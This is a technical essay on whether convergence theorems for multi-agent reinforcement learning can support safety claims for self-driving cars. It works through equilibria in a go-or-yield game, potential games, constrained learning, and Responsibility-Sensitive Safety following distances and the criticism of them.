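Suppose both cars use the same policy, which has no memory and no input that distinguishes one car from the other. All it can learn is a probability $p$ of going. Against a car that goes with probability $p$, yielding earns 0 and going earns on average

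$$(1-p)-cp = 1-(1+c)\,p.$$

Going is better than yielding while $p$ is below $1/(1+c)$, so training raises $p$. Above that value, yielding is better and training lowers $p$. Training therefore converges to $p = 1/(1+c)$, where both actions have the same expected reward. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither car can gain by changing its policy alone. But the cars still crash whenever both go, which happens in a fraction $1/(1+c)^2$ of encounters.

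With $c = 99$, each car goes 1 percent of the time, and they crash in one encounter in 10,000. Both cars yield in 98 percent of encounters, so traffic barely moves. The average reward is 0, the same as for a car that always yields.

The crash rate is much worse if the cars try again whenever both have yielded. The equilibrium stays the same, because another try is worth 0 on average, but now every encounter continues until at least one car goes. The share that ends in a crash is

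$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{1+2c},$$

or one in 199. At ten decisions per second, the cars would wait about five seconds on average and then occasionally drive into each other. A higher penalty reduces the crashes but lengthens the wait. For a crash probability of one in a billion per decision, $c$ would have to be about 31,600, and a car would get through on only one decision in 16,000.

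The same game has two equilibria without crashes. In one, car 1 always goes and car 2 always yields, and in the other the roles are reversed. A shared policy can learn either of them if it has an input that distinguishes the cars, such as which one is on the main road. Real cars rarely meet in perfectly symmetrical positions, so the example exaggerates the problem. But it shows that one reward function can have both safe and unsafe equilibria, so a proof that training reaches an equilibrium does not rule out the unsafe ones.

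### Two kinds of equilibrium

The general definition allows for a small error $\varepsilon$. A set of policies is an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium if, for every car $i$ and every alternative policy $\tilde\pi^i$,

$$J^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) \le J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) + \varepsilon,$$

where $J^i$ is car $i$'s expected discounted reward and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other cars. Each car chooses its actions independently of the others' random choices.

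A coarse correlated equilibrium also allows a shared signal, such as a traffic light, that recommends an action to each car. No car can gain on average by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. In the go-or-yield game, a light that gives each car the right of way half the time is such an equilibrium. The cars never crash and each earns 0.5 on average, whereas a car that ignored the light and always went would lose 49 on average.

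However, following a much worse signal can also be an equilibrium. Suppose the signal sends both cars into the gap in one case in 199 and exactly one car in all the others, with each car equally likely to be the one sent. Both cars earn 0 on average. A car that ignored the signal and always yielded would also earn 0, and one that always went would do far worse. The same cars with the same rewards can therefore be in equilibrium at crash rates of zero, one in 10,000 or one in 199.

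Equilibrium is also a property of a set of policies that drive together, not of any one policy. One manufacturer might train a fleet in which the northbound car always goes first, and another might train a fleet in which the eastbound car does. Each fleet is in equilibrium on its own, but when a northbound car from the first meets an eastbound car from the second, both go. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that share a single reward. When several joint actions are equally good, a central planner can choose one, but separate learners may each choose their part of a different one.

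### What "converged" can mean

Developers may say that training has converged when the learning curve (the average reward over time) flattens, when the network's weights or actions stop changing, or when the policies reach an equilibrium.

A flat learning curve is weak evidence that policies have converged. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman et al., 2021) describes a game with two states and two agents, A and B. In one state A earns 2 and B earns 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The game switches state if the agents choose different actions and stays put if they choose the same one. The total reward is 2 at every step whatever they do, so the learning curve for total reward is flat from the start. The agents may still keep changing their policies forever, because each can exploit any fixed choice the other makes.

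Stable weights are better evidence, but a developer can also produce them by shrinking each update. Yan and Liu support their claim of convergence with two training curves, one of the average score and one of how much the actions still change between updates. Neither curve measures whether a car could do better with a different policy.

An assessor can test for equilibrium more directly by freezing the policies of all the cars but one, training that car further, and measuring how much its reward rises. A large gain disproves equilibrium, while a small gain supports it, although the extra training may have missed a better policy. Mixing cars from separate training runs is also worthwhile, because a jump in collisions would show that the runs had settled on different conventions.

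When several cars learn at once, a tiny change in one car's policy can reverse another car's best action. In the go-or-yield game with $c = 99$, going earns 0.1 on average if the other car goes 0.9 percent of the time, but loses 0.1 if it goes 1.1 percent of the time. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learner faces a fixed decision problem only while the other agents' policies stay fixed, so the usual guarantees for a single learner do not apply when all agents learn at once. Impossibility results also show that no learning rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent adjusts its policy without using the other agents' rewards.

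### Why no general method is likely

If a game has finitely many states and actions and discounts later rewards, it always has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent's policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state and does not change with time. A network that maps the current observation to an action, without taking time as an input, is a stationary policy.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proved that even approximating a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though it may be very hard to find. A standard example is a huge maze of one-way corridors, in which each room has at most one way in and one way out. Anyone who starts in a room with no way in must eventually reach a room with no way out, but the walk may pass through an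 astronomical number of rooms. A fast method for a PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is hard even when there are only two players, they take turns, and a fixed margin of error is allowed. Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is at least as hard, because every stationary Nash equilibrium is also a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium.

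In turn-taking games, only one player acts at a time, so the shared signal has no purpose and the difficulty might come entirely from the underlying Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues ruled this out in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (July 2026). In their games, both players affect the rewards but only one affects how the state changes, and computing a coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-hard, even if each player has just two actions. For equilibria that must hold from every state, the proof needs no further assumption. For equilibria that only have to hold on average over the starting states, it relies on an unproved conjecture to show hardness at a fixed margin of error, but not at a margin that shrinks as the game grows.

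Some equilibria remain learnable. Daskalakis and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for learning coarse correlated equilibria in which the policy may also depend on the time step, and the amount of experience it needs grows only linearly with the number of agents. If the rules of the game are known, we can compute such an equilibrium simply by solving the last step as a one-off game, then the second-to-last step given that solution, and so on back to the start.

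Such policies are better suited to board games than to driving. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 1 percent, the algorithm would plan about 460 steps ahead. At ten steps per second, each car would need a separate policy for every tenth of a second over 46 seconds, and all the cars would have to agree on the starting time. They would also need a common source of random numbers, which a connected fleet could share by radio but human drivers could not.

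These hardness results concern the worst case, so training may well find an equilibrium at a particular roundabout. But a developer can't rely on a general theorem that self-play will find one efficiently, and any argument that it will has to use some special structure of the game.

### Games in which learners climb the same hill

The best-studied structure of this kind is the Markov potential game. In such a game there is a single function $\Phi$, the potential, that tracks every agent's gains. Whenever one agent changes its policy and the others keep theirs,

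$$J^i(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) - J^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) = \Phi(\tilde\pi^i,\pi^{-i}) - \Phi(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}).$$

The simplest potential game is a fleet in which all cars receive the same reward, and that reward is the potential. Go-or-yield is also a potential game. Its potential is 0 if both cars yield, 1 if exactly one goes, and $1-c$ if both go. For example, if car 1 is going and car 2 switches from yielding to going, car 2's reward and the potential both fall by $c$.

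Leonardos and colleagues prove convergence for gradient ascent, in which every agent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most improves its own reward. Because the potential tracks each agent's gains, the agents' steps together form one step uphill on $\Phi$. If the steps are small enough, each update raises $\Phi$ by at least a fixed multiple of the squared length of the step. The potential has a maximum, so the steps can't all stay large, and the agents eventually reach a point where no small change helps much. For the policies in the proof, an agent that can't gain much from small changes can't gain much from large ones either, so this point is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

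The number of updates needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ if every agent knows its exact gradient. If agents estimate their gradients from sampled experience, as in practice, it grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$. The full bound for exact gradients is

$$T = \frac{16\,n\,\gamma\,D^2\,S\,A\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2},$$

with $n$ agents, $S$ joint states, at most $A$ actions per agent and a largest potential of $\Phi_{\max}$. The factor $D$ is at least 1 and grows if the starting states used in training rarely include situations that matter later.

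Suppose two cars share a reward of at most 1 per step, with 2,500 coarse joint states, five actions each and $\gamma = 0.99$, so their total discounted reward is at most 100. Even with $D = 1$, the bound for an error of 1 is about $4\times10^{17}$ updates. Training usually needs far fewer in practice, but then the theorem doesn't explain why it worked. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of joint states, which is enormous for the 16 roundabout cars.

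The permitted error matters for safety because an agent may lose that much reward through crashes. In the go-or-yield game with $c = 99$, an error of 0.01 allows roughly one crash per 10,000 encounters beyond any in the equilibrium itself. Reducing this to one in 10 million requires an error 1,000 times smaller. The bound on the number of updates then grows by a factor of a million with exact gradients, and by a factor of $10^{18}$ with sampled ones.

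Even if the numbers were better, the theorem would guarantee only that some policy during the first $T$ updates is close to an equilibrium, not that the final one is. It also wouldn't guarantee that the equilibrium is a good one. In the go-or-yield game, two separately trained policies would almost always reach one of the safe equilibria, because a car that goes slightly more often makes yielding more attractive to the other. But when the cars share one policy, the average potential is $2p-(1+c)p^2$, which is highest at $p = 1/(1+c)$, so increasing the potential leads to the equilibrium with crashes.

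### Yan and Liu's conditions for driving

Most games are not potential games, and it is hard to tell from the rewards alone whether a game is one. In the two-state game that Leonardos and colleagues describe, neither agent's action affects its immediate reward, so each state on its own is trivially a potential game. The whole game is not a potential game because the agents prefer different next states.

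Yan and Liu therefore looked for conditions that a developer could check when designing a reward. Each car's reward must have the form

$$r^i = \alpha_i\, r^i_{\text{self}} + \sum_{j\ne i}\beta_{ij}\, r_{ij}.$$

The first part depends only on the car's own state and action. The second is a sum over pairs of cars, and its basic term is the same for both cars in a pair ($r_{ij} = r_{ji}$). Each car's next position and speed must also depend only on its own current state and action. The kinematic bicycle model meets this condition because steering one car does not physically move another.

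This form suits many driving objectives. In the merge experiment, each car loses reward for driving faster or slower than 15 m/s and for accelerating or braking hard. Pairs of cars in the same lane lose reward when they are close to colliding, and pairs in different lanes lose it when they would reach the merge point at nearly the same time. The game has nine players: one car on the ramp, the four nearest motorway cars ahead of it and the four nearest behind it. One network controls all nine and chooses only their acceleration.

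For comparison, Yan and Liu trained a single car with the same rewards while the other cars followed the intelligent driver model (IDM). They tested both designs in 500 simulated merges with each type of traffic, and in 100 merges with traffic recorded on Interstate 80 in California. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Other traffic | Collisions, multi-agent (%) | Collisions, single-agent (%) | Speed, multi-agent (m/s) | Speed, single-agent (m/s) |
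|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent policy | 0 | 0 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| IDM | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Constant speed | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Recorded | 0 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

In simulated traffic, training as a game did not measurably change the collision rate. The multi-agent policy drove more smoothly, with an average acceleration of 0.5 m/s² when driving among copies of itself, compared with 3.0 for the single-agent policy. However, it was much slower in IDM traffic. Its collision rate was clearly better only in recorded traffic, where the human drivers also had no collisions. By the $3/n$ rule, one hundred merges without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 3 percent.

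An equilibrium guarantees little when other drivers don't follow it. In the constant-speed test, the merging car slowed almost to a standstill and still sometimes collided. Yan and Liu also didn't compare their design with multi-agent training that breaks the potential-game conditions, so the experiment can't show whether those conditions made any difference.

### Does the theorem cover the experiment?

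A simple check shows whether a game can have a potential. If the cars change their policies one at a time until each has its original policy again, the potential must return to its original value, so the gains and losses the cars get from their own changes must add up to zero.

The first problem is that drivers react to each other. Yan and Liu's proof requires that when one car changes its policy, every other car's path stays the same. Their condition on physical motion doesn't ensure this, because their policies take the positions of all the cars as input. Suppose two cars each earn 1 for driving fast and 0 for driving slowly. Car 1 can either always drive fast or match car 2's speed. At first both always drive fast, and then they make four changes:

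1. Car 2 slows down and loses 1.
2. Car 1 switches to matching car 2, so it slows down too and loses 1.
3. Car 2 speeds up again and gains 1. Car 1 speeds up with it, but only the gain of the car that changed its policy counts.
4. Car 1 switches back to always driving fast. It was already doing so, so it gains nothing.

The total is −1, so this game has no potential, even though its rewards and physics meet Yan and Liu's conditions.

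*Towards An Analytical Framework for Dynamic Potential Games* (Guo and Zhang, 2023) proves that potentials exist for a class of games in which each player's control depends only on its own state, provided the cost functions have a suitable structure. Cars in such a game could not brake for one another. Allowing players a wider range of policies makes the conditions on the rewards and the motion stricter. For one standard class, with linear motion and quadratic costs, the paper shows that under a technical condition on the controls, a potential exists only if all players have identical costs. A common reward for the whole fleet is therefore the most reliable way to obtain a potential game among cars that react to each other.

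The pair weights are a second problem. Yan and Liu's theorem lets $\beta_{ij}$ differ from $\beta_{ji}$, so a collision may count more for one car than for the other. Suppose a crash lowers car 1's score by 1 point and car 2's by 2, and both cars start by yielding. Car 1 goes, which leaves its pair term unchanged. Car 2 then goes too and loses 2. Car 1 returns to yielding and gains 1, and car 2 then returns to yielding with no change. These changes again sum to −1.

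This second problem is easy to fix. *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Liu, 2025) uses the same weight for every pair in an earlier version of the theorem. Different weights can also be harmless, because the convergence proof of Leonardos and colleagues still works if each agent's gains are a fixed positive multiple of the change in potential. This is always possible with two cars and positive weights, but with three cars it requires $\beta_{12}\beta_{23}\beta_{31} = \beta_{13}\beta_{32}\beta_{21}$.

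Even a corrected theorem would not apply to the trained network. The proof covers tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. Changing the policy in one state doesn't affect it in the others, which is why a policy that can't gain from small changes can't gain from large ones. In a neural network, one weight affects the action in many states, and training can get stuck at a poor policy that no small change improves. All nine cars also share the same weights, so training never tests what happens when only one car changes its policy.

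The proof also requires that every car know the full state, whereas each car in the experiment observes mainly its own motion and the nearest cars ahead and behind. Each car also receives its number among the nine players and an input showing whether it is on the ramp, both of which help to avoid the go-or-yield problem. On a real motorway, the cars would need some way to agree on this numbering.

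Finally, the proof requires every state to have a nonzero probability of occurring under any policies. Random starting positions could ensure this for a finite set of states. But positions and speeds in the experiment are continuous, and Yan and Liu excluded starts with less than 7 metres between successive cars or less than 4 seconds to a collision. The policies may still reach such states during training, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover them, and they are the states closest to a crash.

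Training could still converge in the experiment, because the algorithm adds the rewards into one score, counting each pair once, and adjusts a single network to raise that score. This is ordinary optimisation by one learner, which doesn't need a potential game to converge. The theorem matters only for the further claim that the result is an equilibrium for cars with their own interests. An operator of a connected fleet may not need that claim, because it can give all its cars the same objective.

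Yan, Vamvoudakis and Liu close some of these gaps in an October 2026 follow-up, *Meta-Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Fast Adaptation of Interactive Policies*. They use one weight per pair, let the network observe all the cars, and claim convergence only to an approximate equilibrium. They acknowledge that sharing one network may exclude better policies, although they saw no sign of this in their simulations. The new policies still react to other cars, so the first problem remains.

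The study also tests what happens when the surrounding drivers change. A policy trained for one mix of aggressive and cautious drivers, then adapted to other mixes with further training, collided in 6 of 5,000 merges. A policy trained from the start to adapt quickly had no collisions, and neither did policies trained for each mix. An equilibrium reached with one set of drivers is therefore at best a starting point for training with another.

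### Limits on average cost

Since rewards can trade crashes against progress, researchers also study constrained Markov games, in which safety is a separate requirement. Each car maximises its reward subject to a limit such as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t k_t\right] \le d,$$

where $k_t$ is 1 if a collision happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A common training method puts a price on violations, raises the price while the average cost exceeds $d$, and lowers it again when the cost falls below. The developer no longer has to guess the right crash penalty.

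However, the limit applies to an average over many episodes, so it permits a crash in any one of them. Discounting weakens the limit further. At ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision after 30 seconds counts only 5 percent as much as an immediate one, so a limit of $d = 0.001$ would allow crashes in 2 percent of episodes if they all happened that late. Cars may also exceed the limit throughout training, before the penalty weight has settled. Requiring the cars to keep their distance at every step is much stronger, and a limit on an average can't express that requirement unless the limit is exactly zero.

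Distance limits also involve several cars at once. Suppose two cars facing each other have 5 metres more than the required gap. Either can safely move 5 metres closer if the other stays still, but if both do, they end up 5 metres too close. Whether one car meets the limit thus depends on what the other does, both during learning and when the cars run different software.

According to *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018), no earlier work offered a practical way to find equilibria with continuous variables and shared constraints when agents react to the current state. Methods existed for potential games in which agents fix their whole sequence of actions in advance, but these equilibria generally differ from those reached when agents can react, even if nothing in the game is random. A car that can't react to new observations would also be of little use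 in traffic.

### Bounds on learning from limited data

Other results bound how much performance a planner loses by learning from limited experience. *Multi-agent Uncertainty-Aware Pessimistic Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called MA-PMBRL, in which each car learns a model of how traffic responds to its actions and shares data with cars within radio range. The car then evaluates its policy under the worst model that still fits the data reasonably well, which discourages manoeuvres that look good only because the car has little experience of them.

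Wen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap in expected discounted reward between the best possible policy and the learned ones, summed over all the cars. The bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, over the randomness in data collection. This probability is not the share of trips without a crash.

A small gap would be reassuring only if the best policy under the reward were safe. In the study's simulations, a car's reward at each step is its own speed plus 0.85 times the speeds of the cars ahead and behind, minus 7.5 if another vehicle is within its emergency braking range. When all three cars drive at the top speed of 13.9 m/s, the reward is 37.5 if the car keeps enough distance and 30 if it doesn't. Tailgating at full speed therefore brings a much higher reward than driving slowly at a safe distance, as long as no crash occurs.

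The limit is also too loose to be informative. One part of it shrinks as the cars collect more data, and shrinks faster if they can share data widely, but another part stays constant. With the study's discount factor of 0.98 and only two possible actions, the constant part is about 7,000 times the largest possible gap between any two policies.

The proof's assumptions also fit the experiment poorly. The proof assumes that each car has a separate decision problem with fixed rules, but the experiment has eight cars that change each other's surroundings as they learn. It also assumes that data points are independent, although successive moments of a drive are closely related. Finally, it covers a simple class of policies, not the deep networks that Wen and colleagues used. In the simulations, MA-PMBRL outperformed most of the other learning methods but fell short of a conventional car-following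 model in some scenarios.

### What a useful theorem would have to cover

A convergence theorem could contribute directly to a safety case only if it covered the following:

- **The network in the car.** The policy uses continuous, incomplete and noisy observations, and several cars may share its weights.
- **The training that took place.** The result must apply to the final weights after a realistic number of updates, and its numerical limits must be small enough to exclude something.
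- **Safety itself.** The theorem must bound the probability of a collision, or show that the cars keep their distance at every step. A bound on average reward is not enough.
- **Every equilibrium that training might reach.** If some equilibria involve crashes, the theorem must show that training avoids them.
- **Other drivers.** Pedestrians, human drivers and cars with different software do not follow the equilibrium policy, and their behaviour may change after deployment.
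- **Rare states.** The guarantee must hold in near-collisions, even if training seldom or never included them.

None of the results above comes close to meeting all six requirements. Convergence evidence is still useful during development, since a policy that keeps changing is hard to test and a change in conventions between training runs can reveal a serious weakness. A more promising basis for the safety claim is a separate component that limits the car's actions and whose guarantee holds for any policy, converged or not.

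## Setting a provable limit on vehicle behaviour

A provable limit is a condition on the positions and speeds of vehicles that rules out a collision as long as certain assumptions hold. The proof uses only a model of how vehicles move, so it applies to any policy that keeps to the limit, regardless of the neural network behind it. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for following, merging and crossing. Its mathematics is mostly sound, but its guarantee fails if a driver ahead brakes harder or the road is more slippery than assumed. More general methods compute everything other vehicles could do, which becomes unworkable beyond a few vehicles. With either approach, the value of the proof depends mainly on the developer's assumptions about other road users.

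### States with no way out

The safe set $S$ contains all states in which the vehicles keep the required clearances. Vehicles that are in $S$ now may not stay in it. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h in a roundabout, ten metres behind a stationary car, needs 16 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid a collision unless it can swerve.

A provable limit has to exclude such states too. It therefore uses a smaller set $K$ inside $S$ that the vehicles never leave once they are in it. Such a set is called forward invariant. If $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$, this means that

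$$x(0)\in K \;\Rightarrow\; x(t)\in K \ \text{ for all } t\ge 0.$$

Whether this holds depends on how the car drives, so the proof also has to specify what the car does at the edge of $K$, such as braking fully.

Take a car at speed $v$ with a stationary obstacle at distance $d$ and brakes that deliver a deceleration $b$. Its margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

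Let $K$ be the states in which $m$ is at least zero. Under full braking, $d$ and the stopping distance $v^2/(2b)$ both shrink at the rate $v$, so $m$ stays constant. A car that starts to brake fully while in $K$ therefore stops in time. This holds for every speed and distance, including combinations that no test tried.

The argument holds only if the car can brake at a deceleration of at least $b$. If a car in a roundabout is travelling at 50 km/h and starts braking at the last moment that 6 m/s² would allow, but its brakes deliver only 5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h.

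### The following distance, term by term

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to moving traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. The best-known part of RSS is a minimum distance between a rear car with speed $v_r$ and a front car with speed $v_f$.

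In the worst case the rules allow for, the front car suddenly brakes at $b_f$. The rear car takes a response time $\rho$ to react and may still be accelerating at $a$ during that time. In the response time it covers $v_r\rho$ at its original speed, plus $\tfrac12 a\rho^2$ because it speeds up. Its speed is then $v_r+a\rho$, and braking at $b_r$ from that speed takes another $(v_r+a\rho)^2/(2b_r)$. The front car also moves forward by $v_f^2/(2b_f)$ before it stops, which reduces the gap needed:

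$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The formula compares only where the cars stop. This is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, because after their speeds match, the front car is slower and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² and can count on braking at 4 m/s², and the front car may brake at 8 m/s². The distance in metres is then

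$$7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 - 14.1 = 27.8.$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives how many cars per hour could pass in one lane if each were 4.6 metres long and kept exactly this distance at 15 m/s.

| Assumption | Distance (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 28 | 1,660 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 17 | 2,560 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 31 | 1,530 |
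| Response takes 1 second instead of 0.5 | 43 | 1,140 |
| Front car can stop instantly | 42 | 1,160 |

Assuming that the front car can brake at up to 10 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity fairly little, but assuming that it could stop instantly would reduce capacity by almost a third. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, since they determine what drivers may expect of each other.

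The distance is useful only with a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too small, for instance because the front car slows down. RSS calls this rule the proper response. The rear car may keep accelerating at up to $a$ for the response time, and must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is large enough again or it has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than $b_f$. The proof is by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is large enough, and the proper response prevents one from when the gap becomes too small until it is large enough again.

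*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that the car-following rule is safe and optimal, using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. It also translates the verified model into Python code while preserving the proof. Errors in the algebra are therefore unlikely to cause failures.

### Merging, crossing and hidden road users

Two cars side by side on a motorway are much closer than 28 metres, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. RSS assumes that both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then stop drifting. A situation is dangerous only if both the lengthwise and the sideways distance are too small, and the required response depends on which became too small last. If a car in the next lane drifts across, both cars have to stop moving towards each other. If a car already in the same lane gets too close from behind,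 it has to brake.

At junctions and roundabouts, the cars follow different routes, and one route usually has priority. Under RSS, the situation is safe if the car without priority can still stop before it reaches the other route. With the same values as before, a car approaching the roundabout at 10 m/s needs at least 22 metres to stop before the circulating lane. If it is closer than that, it may continue only if one car is clearly ahead and the rule for following another car would hold between them, or if the two cars can't reach any shared point at the same time.

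Priority does not allow a car to drive into someone. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a car with a green light must brake if it has enough distance to do so. A car must also try to brake or swerve out of danger when another driver fails to respond properly, provided this doesn't break its duties to anyone else.

Hidden road users require further assumptions. A car that pulls out from behind a building can't rule out that someone is approaching at 200 km/h, so under RSS it may assume that hidden road users stay below a maximum speed, which depends on the road and on who has priority. A driver following another car may also assume that the car ahead keeps its own distance from whatever is in front of it. This assumption can fail badly if the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle.

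For pedestrians, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same formula with different values. A pedestrian standing in a residential street who takes half a second to respond, and who accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², could move half a metre, so cars must be able to stop outside that radius. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, they give a distance of about 15 metres, although the formula yields only about 5 metres with these values. Where cars have priority, they may assume that a pedestrian on the pavement will stay there.

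### What "responsible" means

In RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions happen if everyone complies. If only one car complies among human drivers, it won't be responsible for a crash but may still be in one. For example, a car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, can't prevent them from hitting it.

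The word "responsible" suggests more than the mathematics supports. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, argues only informally for the claim about responsibility, because the underlying principles have no formal definitions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates parts of RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions to expose ambiguities hidden in the original equations.

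According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), two cars that receive information late may disagree about when the situation became dangerous, and therefore about who reacted too late. The rules can also blame the wrong driver. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the case of a vehicle that helps others by departing from the proper response. An example might be a car that brakes too late to make room for a skidding lorry.

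Some crashes have no responsible party among those involved. If a car swerves around a stationary vehicle and the car behind hits that vehicle, the driver behind relied on an assumption that RSS permits, and the driver who swerved was not in the crash. An assessor should therefore count all crashes in tests, including those for which RSS would blame someone else.

### A standard list of assumptions

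IEEE 2846, published in 2022, is a standard for the assumptions that any such model has to make. It covers common situations, such as following another vehicle or meeting a crossing pedestrian, and lists which properties of other road users the developer must bound. For a vehicle ahead, the only listed property is its hardest braking. For one behind, the list includes its highest acceleration, its weakest braking and its longest response time.

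The bounds should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard leaves developers and regulators to set the values. Its working group found only two regulatory precedents at the time. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN's lane-keeping regulation treats braking by the system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

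The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system, according to IEEE's *WG* page. IEEE 3321, a recommended practice, explains how to choose and validate the values. An amendment published in May 2026 adds situations and types of road user, according to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). All eight voting members of the working group are companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, so regulators should check independently whether the chosen values are cautious enough.

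Traffic recordings can supply the values, but these depend heavily on the sample. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) reports the highest values from almost three hours of traffic on a university campus in Aachen. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the vehicle ahead never braked harder than 2.01 m/s². If this value replaces 8 m/s² in the worked example, the RSS formula gives a required distance of zero.

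### Objections to RSS and the replies

A distance of zero can't be right, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) explain in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. A rear car that brakes harder than the front one may hit it even if it would otherwise stop further back, because the gap is smallest while both cars are moving. The original proof covers only rear cars that brake less hard than the car in front. Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula gives 2.2 metres for the Aachen value. That distance is safe as long as the driver ahead brakes no harder than 2.01 m/s², which is an unsafe assumption on a public road.

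Their wider criticism is that a car rarely has the values the formula needs. Braking depends on tyres, brake temperature, slope and the road surface, and a car in a bend needs part of its grip for turning. On a 10 percent downhill slope, both cars lose about 1 m/s² of braking, which raises the distance in the worked example from 28 to 37 metres. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a car on ice behind one on a good surface would need a gap of more than half a kilometre. If developers planned for the worst conditions everywhere, no one would want to use the car.

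Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hills, and proving safety in each with its own values. It remains uncertain whether the car has correctly recognised which part it is in. This makes the problem easier to manage but doesn't remove it, since a car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt relies on a proof that doesn't hold on ice. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the study and employed one of its authors, so the criticism came partly from the supporters of RSS.

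*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the distance continuously. The system sets the car's assumed braking to the grip of the road surface multiplied by gravity, up to the limit of the brakes. On packed snow with a grip of 0.3, the assumed braking would be 2.9 m/s², and the distance in the worked example would grow to 40 metres if the car ahead could still brake at 8 m/s². The system also adds distance when visibility is poor, and adds more at higher speeds. As with the divided domain, the guarantee depends on judging the road surface correctly.

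Perception errors can make the rule ineffective. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car can't keep its distance from a vehicle it hasn't detected. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem, to be solved with independent sensor systems and its own validation. This division is reasonable, but it means an RSS proof covers only one part of the safety case.

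A post on the forum LessWrong, *proveably safe self driving cars*, originally claimed that cars following RSS would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong, provided that other cars followed the rules too. A critic objected that roads can be slippery and that real pedestrians don't follow RSS. The author conceded that the claim should have been about causing accidents rather than being in them, and that it needed more conditions. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", which the author added to the title. The critic was right about the original wording, but the narrower claim is still useful if a developer lists the assumptions and shows how often each one fails.

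Others object that RSS is too cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test situations, describes RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with shorter ones based on physical limits. The shorter distances make sense for finding situations that a very good driver could barely survive, but they leave no room for error in normal driving. RSS also doesn't guarantee anything about traffic flow, since a car that never moves complies with it. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to air taxis, notes this lack of a guarantee.

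Recent work has mostly adapted RSS or used it as a benchmark. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), for example, uses it as one of four reference drivers, alongside two from the UN's lane-keeping regulation. Such comparisons can show whether a planner brakes as early as RSS would, but not how often RSS's assumptions fail in real traffic.

### Everything another vehicle could do

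RSS needs a separate rule for each type of situation. Reachability analysis instead computes a vehicle's reachable set, which contains every state it could get to within a given time. Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed a widely used version for road traffic, often called set-based prediction.

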